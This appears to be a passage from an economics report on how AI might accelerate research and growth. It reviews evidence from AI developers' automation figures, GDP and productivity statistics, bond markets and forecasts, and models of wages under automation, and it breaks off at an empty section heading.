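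Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent a point. They compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Experiments on the early coding tools had not shown a clear benefit, and one found that the tools slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent a point over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent a point.

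So the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but the conclusion depends on $r$. If $r$ is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, slightly below the 9 percent implied by the engineers' reports. With the METR survey's figures, the loop would still fall short. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points therefore understates the gain from the latest point.

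Even a self-sustaining loop could be temporary. If a developer needs two processes to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, the other becomes a bottleneck and the gains eventually stop. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can make it at most twice as fast.

In one experiment, METR had AI agents search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, whereas spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they are only weak evidence about research in general.

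An acceleration might also be narrow, with AI becoming extremely good at work that has quick, reliable feedback, such as programming and mathematics, but improving much more slowly elsewhere. An AI researcher can change an algorithm and measure the result within hours, whereas a biologist may need a slow and expensive laboratory experiment to test an idea. If AI improved this unevenly, economic growth would speed up much less than AI research.

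### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that never went directly into a public product. If experiments are a bottleneck, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between researchers and experiments is 0.5, and the two have equal weights, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research output.

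Better algorithms can reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they would not solve this if researchers could trust only tests that were at least, say, a hundredth the size of the final training run. A fixed stock of chips would then allow a fixed number of such tests, however good the algorithms got, because improvements would make the tests and the final run more productive by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, based on limited data, suggests software alone could not set off an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

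It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Developers already use small runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. Some ideas need no experiment. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from the data whether labour and computing power are strong complements or good substitutes in AI research.

The transformer's history seems to favour the bottleneck view, since its largest benefits appeared only in large training runs. In an extreme case discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available computing power. But the researchers also give a good counterargument, which is that developers may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to have ever more chips. If their stock of chips stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms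 that do more with small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

The objection weakens if AI computing capacity keeps growing. Worldwide, it has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. That allows many more experiments, but progress then depends partly on the supply of chips, power and money. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

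A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and staff, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would replace some of the staff with AI agents, and the cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

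### How long each round takes

The formula for $g_A$ assumes continuous improvement, with each small gain immediately helping to find the next. In practice someone has to train a new model first, which can take three months or more, while the sixth doubling in the table above takes only about five weeks when $r$ is 1.4.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. He shows that capability can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth may still be very fast without that. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of $A$ instead of a power of it, then

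$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A, \qquad A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}}$$

If $A$ starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time and 20 million after two, but it never becomes infinite. The models in most of this literature use powers of $A$, so they rule out this kind of growth by assumption.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that when research moves fast, the time each development cycle takes becomes the limit. Developers may be able to shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training each successor from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go. The paper's central quantity, which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When it is below 1, the effect weakens from one cycle to the next.

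Both papers make infinite growth look less likely, but they do little to rule out a dramatic acceleration. If each round took three months and only doubled software efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year, compared with about 6-fold at the pace in the table's first row.

The epidemic-style model also allows for several developers learning from one another. Shared improvements can make the field as a whole self-amplifying even if no single developer is. A calculation for one company, such as the one for Anthropic's engineers, could therefore leave out part of the feedback loop.

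### What developers report

The most detailed published measure is an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research its models do. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time staff spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. The share that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

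That is a very fast rise, but the index measures a share of tasks, not the pace of progress. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the research for free and staff moved to the other 74 percent. By the formula for bottleneck tasks, research effort would rise by 35 percent if tasks can't replace one another at all, and by a factor of 2.2 at Tadepalli's value of $\sigma$. That is roughly in line with the gains in METR's survey. The calculation leaves out the time people spend supervising Claude and the help Claude gives them with the tasks they still lead.

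The index is also hard to check. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks Claude leads. If those are mainly the easy ones, automating the remaining 74 percent may take much longer.

Other figures from the companies have similar limits. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the amount of code each engineer merges in a day has risen about eightfold since 2024. These figures don't measure discoveries, and engineers using AI may simply be writing longer programs. Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research project. Its Mythos Preview model chose better than the human researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging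 tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds these systems useful. But if research input is growing that much faster, progress should be speeding up too. If it isn't, $r$ must be lower than past data suggest. Finding out which is true requires knowing how a developer divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI, and no developer publishes that.

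## What output, adoption, markets and forecasts show so far

Faster AI research changes the economy only once firms use what it produces, so any effect on output comes later and may be small at first. This is consistent with all three views of growth. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, growth rises by half a percentage point over about fifty years. People who predict explosive growth expect it after machines can do nearly all work, which they can't do yet. American growth of 2 or 3 percent in 2026 would fit all three views, so how firms use AI and what investors do with their money are more useful evidence.

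### Output and productivity

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, because growth can change sharply within a year. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

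Output per hour worked is a better guide to whether AI is making people more productive. The table gives official figures for American business outside farming, as reported in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) and *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (the Polish newspaper Parkiet, 2026).

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
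| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 3.6% |

Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than before, close to the 0.8 points that Aghion and Bunel associate with computers and the internet after 1995. But the timing doesn't fit AI well. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and productivity growth then slowed from 3.2 to 2.1 percent while more firms adopted AI. The official figure for 2025 is also below the 2.7 percent that Brynjolfsson cited against Acemoglu.

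These statistics are too imprecise to show an effect as small as the one Acemoglu expects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4 percent and later revised it to 2.1 percent. That revision alone changed the year's growth by more than twice the annual effect Acemoglu expects. The effect Aghion and Bunel estimate, about one percentage point of labour productivity growth a year, should become visible if it persists for several years.

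Labour's share of output fell to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had been declining slowly for two decades before current AI tools existed, so AI can't explain most of the fall.

### The investment boom

Economists who comment on the growth figures mostly credit the building of AI. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the first estimate for the third quarter. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent and in software at 9.6 percent. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas told Bloomberg that AI wasn't the only driver of growth; consumer spending grew at 3.8 percent. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects growth to rely increasingly on a boom in capital spending, dpa-AFX reports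 in *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026).

The boom adds less to GDP than the investment figures suggest. When an American company buys a billion dollars' worth of chips from Taiwan, investment rises by a billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so GDP doesn't change. Only work done in the United States counts, such as designing chips, putting up buildings and writing software. Imports of AI equipment surged in the third quarter. Rainey adds that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, though Boston 25 News, in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

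Software investment is hard to measure. Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing spending by a price index, so a lower price estimate means more real investment. In November, the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) attributes this largely to new data on software prices. That seems overstated, because the estimate of growth before adjusting for inflation also rose, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so lower prices of all kinds account for only about a third of the revision.

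Nobody quoted on these figures attributes any measurable part of the growth to firms using AI. In *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, written for the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, Santaniello and Moroz (2026) write that AI's effect so far is clearer in investment than in productivity.

*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how productive AI must become for investment in it to be profitable. Windfall Trust's AI economics newsletter summarises the results in *Brief #13*. The five largest cloud companies spent roughly $380 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will spend $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. If companies keep building until one more data centre would earn no profit, the AI sector's productivity must rise by about 170 percent. In the moderate case, the sector grows from about 3 to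 8 percent of GDP and adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. With further productivity booms in 2029 and 2030, the gain could reach 58 points.

Even the moderate case is well above Acemoglu's estimate of 1.5 percent of GDP over a decade. But the calculation shows what companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense, and they may be wrong. They may also build more than the expected returns justify because they fear a rival will get ahead.

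### Adoption

The Census Bureau asks American firms whether they use AI. About 18 percent did in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, a rise of half a point a month. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a Goldman Sachs study which found that past technologies began to lift productivity once about half of businesses had adopted them. At the current pace, AI would reach that level in early 2031, though it could be sooner because adoption often speeds up midway. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around it.

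Software development is among the fields where AI has spread furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

The task model offers one explanation. Suppose AI multiplies coding by 2.8 while the rest of the work, such as choosing what to build and testing it, stays the same. With σ at 0.5, releases rise by 30 percent if coding makes up about 36 percent of the work, and even unlimited coding could raise them by only 56 percent. The finding fits the weak-links view well, but it also fits a σ of 1 with coding at about 25 percent of the work, in which case releases would have no ceiling. The study also doesn't settle how long the other tasks will remain bottlenecks, since developers are already trying to automate testing.

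### The productivity J-curve

Low productivity growth might also be a sign that firms are investing in ways the statistics don't measure. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It takes ten of them off production to retrain colleagues and redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, because the accounts include the ten salaries as a cost but leave out the new ways of working they create. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and everyone produces 15 percent more. Output rises from 90 to 115, so measured productivity rises by 28 percent. The statistics first show a loss that didn't happen and then overstate the gain, so a chart of measured productivity over time looks like a J.

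For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

$$g_{measured} - g_{true} \approx s_U \, g_U - i \, (g_I - g_Y)$$

Here $i$ is hidden investment as a share of output, $g_I$ is its growth and $g_Y$ is the growth of output. The hidden capital that firms have already built up earns a share $s_U$ of income and grows at the rate $g_U$. Suppose, for illustration, that hidden investment is 2 percent of output and grows 30 percentage points a year faster than output. That lowers measured productivity growth by 0.6 points a year. If the hidden capital earns 0.5 percent of income and grows by 20 percent a year, it raises measured growth by 0.1 points. When hidden investment grows no faster than output, only the effect of the hidden capital remains, so measured growth is too high.

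The national accounts count data centres' buildings, chips and most of their software as investment. They don't count the work of reorganising businesses around AI, and much of that work is probably still to come. Santaniello and Moroz write that many businesses still need to redesign their workflows before AI can raise their output.

Poor productivity growth is weak evidence for the J-curve because it looks the same whether or not a boom is coming. A fairer test would compare firms. If the J-curve is right, those that reorganised first should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that started later.

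### Interest rates as a forecast

Long-term interest rates offer evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer or kill them within twenty years have little reason to save today. Fewer people then want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online post, noting that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

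The standard formula for the real interest rate is

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the annual chance of extinction and $g$ is the expected growth of consumption. The number $\theta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\theta$ at 2, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 5 percent, while growth of 10 percent gives 21 and growth of 30 percent gives 61. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds one more point. (Real rates are usually well below 5 percent, so the formula is better at predicting changes than levels.)

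The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and found that high real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. It found similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The paper acknowledges that the bond data show only correlations and that the data points aren't independent. Share prices would be a worse guide, because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

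Investors who are unsure about transformative AI would raise interest rates much less than the formula suggests. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that, within 30 years, everyone will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worthless. A bond that pays out in 30 years would then lose 20 percent of its value, which raises its annual yield by only about three quarters of a percentage point. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.3 points. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think such an outcome is nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they rule it out.

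Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory as well, arguing that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brought new goods, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests whether investors respond to AI news. It examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

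To check that this wasn't chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same year. They also dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for other economic news. Finally, they sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated around releases that moved the date earlier.

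The simple formula implies that rates should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. (With $\theta$ at 2, the two have the same effect on interest rates.) News of faster AI progress might reassure some investors about the risks, but it would be odd for it to make them expect slower growth. The size of the effect is also odd, because if all 30 falls in yields had been permanent, they would add up to nearly 3 points, and long-term yields did not fall nearly that much over the period. Either much of the effect faded after the six weeks or other news pushed yields back up.

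Other economists think yields could fall even if investors expect AI to raise growth. The gains might go mainly to people who own shares in AI companies, while everyone else expects to earn less and saves more in safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year and the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Kung and Paron approach the same puzzle through the government's finances in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue, making government debt safer and more attractive at a lower yield.

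Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives some support to Maresca's explanation. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which a company keeps to itself, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits the idea that investors think closed models concentrate the gains and open models spread them, though other differences between the two groups of releases could also explain it.

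Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. But the study suggests that investors take AI seriously enough to reprice bonds with no direct connection to it. It also weakens the interest-rate test, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are no longer clear evidence that investors expect little from AI.

### What forecasters expect

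Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. The table shows nine of them, including forecasts from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

| Forecast | Growth, in percentage points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks |
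| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Firms automate 23 percent of exposed tasks |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 | Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings |
| ECB, for the euro area | 0.29 | Acemoglu's method, with GPT-4 rating the tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI can replace up to a quarter of current work |
| BIS | 2.5 | AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Cognitive workers become 30 percent more productive, and research speeds up |
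| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Full automation within decades |

The last two are total growth rates, and the others are additions to existing growth. No forecast in the collection lies between 2.8 and 18. Forecasters either estimate the savings from automating some of today's work or assume that machines will do all of it, and hardly anyone models the cases in between.

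The low forecasts agree partly because they share inputs, so the fourteen forecasts provide much less evidence than fourteen independent ones would. The Penn Wharton and IMF forecasts both use 23 percent, the figure for computer vision that Acemoglu used. The BIS took its productivity gain from earlier studies, including those by Goldman Sachs and by Baily and colleagues.

The highest figure isn't quite a prediction either. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch AI's GATE model, has said he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. In GATE, the best policy would have been to invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than 60 times what the five largest cloud companies spent.

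A newer estimate by Santaniello and Moroz is near the bottom of the range. They expect generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5 percent more productive over the next decade. They report that published long-run estimates range from about 1 to more than 12 percent. In their most optimistic scenario, world growth averages close to 3 percent a year in the 2030s, compared with 2.4 percent in their central forecast.

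The *Financial Times* surveyed 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States in October 2026. According to udn's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, a Taiwanese report on the survey, 54 percent expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. This result measures how widely they expect the gains to spread better than how large they expect them to be. The World Bank expects global productivity to grow by only about 0.8 percent a year this decade without a major technological change, so even doubling that rate to about 1.6 percent would produce ordinary growth.

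In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records when AGI would arrive. Its definition required AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happens. If the experts are right, growth over the next decade will provide little evidence about the effects of full automation. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

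### Bets on explosive growth

Some people close to AI development expect far faster growth. Moll and Imas examine a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

Several economists have bet against such growth. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, a Bet On It post about a wager that runs to 2043, Bryan Caplan argues that political obstacles will prevent it. He asks how output could double in a year when getting the right building permits takes a decade.

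Moll's bet has the clearest terms. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side should expect to gain only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

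The odds are only a rough guide to what either side believes. A dollar would be worth less to both sides in a booming economy, which is also why expected growth should raise interest rates. MacAskill's side may therefore need a chance of winning well above 20 percent to make the bet attractive, and Moll would find it easier to pay. MacAskill's winnings would also go to charity, which may value the money differently.

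The threshold is high enough that Moll could win in a world that most economists would call transformed. MacAskill would lose even if income per person grew by 14 percent a year for seven years, which would make it two and a half times as high.

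## What happens to wages when machines can do most work

Moll's bet with MacAskill depends on output per person, which is a poor guide to pay because the labour share can change too. If output triples from 100 to 300 and the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent, total pay rises by half, from 60 to 90, while income from capital rises more than fivefold, from 40 to 210. With output tripled, total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 20 percent.

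In most models of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Economists disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce.

### Displacement and new tasks

Much of the work on automation and wages builds on a task model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Yale. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* explains that automation has a displacement effect in this model, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises demand for the remaining human tasks. New tasks can restore some of the lost demand for labour, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

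Automation is hardest on workers when it saves little money. Suppose robots take over the picking in a warehouse with 50 pickers and 50 packers. If lower prices raise orders by 40 percent, the warehouse needs 70 packers, so 30 of the 100 jobs disappear. If orders double, it needs 100 packers, and total employment stays the same. But if the robots cost almost as much as the pickers did, prices hardly fall, orders hardly rise, and nearly 50 jobs disappear.

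Trammell and Korinek cite research by David Autor and colleagues showing that, in the past, new kinds of work such as web development partly made up for the jobs lost to automation. They add that forecasters who count only how many of today's tasks AI can do may underestimate how long full automation will take.

But new tasks help workers only if machines can't do them too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, and reading and judging the result. A machine with all the basic human abilities could do such a job from the day the job first appeared.

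### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh model an economy whose tasks differ in complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computation a machine needs to do a task. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

With σ at 0.5, $\beta$ for the share of tasks that machines can do and $K$ for capital per worker, output per worker $Y$ and the wage $w$ are

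$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\beta^2}{K} + (1-\beta)^2, \qquad w = (1-\beta)^2 \, Y^2$$

These formulas hold when $K$ is larger than $\beta/(1-\beta)$. Below that point, people still do some of the tasks that machines could do, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. The table starts with $K$ at 10 and ends with it at 100 in the last column.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share | Wage with ten times the capital |
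|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 10 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 19 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.2 | 11% | 31 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Eventually there are too many workers for the few tasks left, and wages fall. More capital delays the fall, since abundant machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But once machines can do every task, the wage drops to 1, no matter how much capital there is.

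Whether the economy ever reaches the last row depends on how complex human tasks can be. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever. If complexity has a limit, perhaps because the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

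- Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows at about 2 percent a year, and wages nearly keep pace.
- Machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do every task within five years, and the collapse comes after about three.
- Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

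With their starting values, full automation leaves the wage 64 percent below its initial level. The wage stays there because the simulations hold all other technology constant. If machines also do research and technology improves rapidly, wages rise again even after a collapse.

When tasks have no maximum complexity, wages keep rising in the long run as long as the human share of tasks shrinks more slowly than capital can grow. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, capital can grow by 18 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically taken over only 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year, so it could speed up tenfold without causing a lasting collapse in wages. But if a unit of capital produced a third of its cost each year instead of half, capital could grow by just under 10 percent a year.

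A maximum seems hard to deny in principle, since brains are finite. But the model also assumes that all the tasks machines can do cost the same to automate. In reality, a task that needs a thousand times more computation would cost more, and firms might leave it to people for a long time.

### Wages set by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) lets this cost differ between tasks. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He then divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs more of as it grows, and supplementary work, which it can keep growing without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary.

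Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. A worker's value is then the computing power they save:

$$w = p \times q$$

Here $q$ is the computing power needed to do the worker's job, and $p$ is what a unit of computing power could produce elsewhere. If replacing an accountant would tie up computers that could otherwise produce $40,000 a year, the accountant earns $40,000.

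Better software doesn't necessarily lower this wage. If every task needed half as much computing power, $q$ would halve, but each unit of computing power would produce twice as much, so $p$ would double and the wage would stay the same. A worker's wage falls when software for their own job improves faster than software for other jobs.

The cost of computing also limits wages in supplementary work. If wages rose above the cost of doing the work with computers, firms would automate it. People still do this work because enough of them compete for it to keep the wage below that cost.

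Some economists expect comparative advantage to protect workers. A country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by specialising in what it is least bad at, and people might do the same when trading with machines. Restrepo replies that a fixed number of people can't do all of any bottleneck work for an ever larger AI economy. Machines have to do that work too, and the cost of using them then sets the price of the work, much as a small country trading with a huge one has to accept the huge country's prices.

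The labour share falls towards zero because computing power grows while the number of people doesn't. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers together have the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, computers would match eight billion brains in 14 to 19 years. If AI could then do all bottleneck work, and replacing a person took as much computation as a brain does, labour could earn at most half of all income. The date is very uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that existing hardware could run up to 100 million simulated workers, which would put the date about five years away.

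Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy their work is worth at least as much outside the zone, because otherwise moving there would raise total output. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AI.

As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. This restriction matters because today's workers also use buildings, vehicles and machines. A zone without AI would have to rent these in competition with the AI economy, where capital might earn far more than it does now. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals what workers would earn with no capital at all, which is less than they earn today with capital. The two models therefore conflict less than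 their conclusions suggest.

The transition could also be hard on individuals even if total wages rise. If automation is limited by computing power, wages in each occupation change gradually and people have time to move. But if it is limited by software, a breakthrough can replace an occupation at once, and workers whose last remaining task it automates take an immediate pay cut. Restrepo assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, whereas *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes the search for new jobs in its projections to 2030.

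### Land and other scarce inputs

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages don't change once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though those who compete most directly with the immigrants may lose. In the same way, machines that are good but imperfect substitutes for people raise wages, while perfect substitutes leave wages unchanged unless technology also makes people more productive.

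This holds if doubling both machines and people doubles output. If production also needs a fixed supply of land or minerals, each additional machine or worker adds less. When technology improves only machines, wages rise if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{s_N}$$

where $s_N$ is the share of income that goes to natural resources, and $\varepsilon$ measures how easily machines as a whole replace people as a whole. If resources earn 5 percent of income, wages rise as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 20. If they earn 20 percent, the limit is 5. With perfect substitutes $\varepsilon$ is infinite, and wages fall towards zero.

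Korinek and Suh get a similar result from their own model. When they assume fixed resources earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment people use. If a robot earns its owner more than a tractor driven by a farmworker, investors build robots, and farmworkers have fewer tractors to work with. In Trammell and Korinek's example, when capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

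The combined effect on wages depends on which technologies developers pursue and how scarce resources become. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economists can say little about either today.

### Services that people want from people

Demand for human services may limit growth, but it could also support wages. Korinek suggests this demand might last in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI systems. Demand for older technologies can also persist after better ones replace them. Trammell and Korinek note that people use horses and sailboats for a much smaller share of tasks than they once did, but that real spending on them has not approached zero.

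Demand for human services wouldn't need to be large to support wages. If people spent only 5 percent of their income on these services and machines did everything else, total pay would match today's level once output had grown twelvefold, and would then rise with the economy. At 18 percent growth a year, output would take 15 years to grow that much. Workers could be much worse off in the meantime if the labour share collapsed before output had grown enough to compensate.

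Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is so firm. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly, never got tired and had the skill of the world's best therapists. If enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human, the cost of that computing power still limits the therapist's wage. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but weaker for sport and religion, where people may be paying for the human involvement itself.

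Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as the work of judges and priests. They find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But the choice may be hard to maintain. If AI judges turned out to be much fairer than human ones, a government would struggle to justify sending defendants to a human court.

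### Workers who train their replacements

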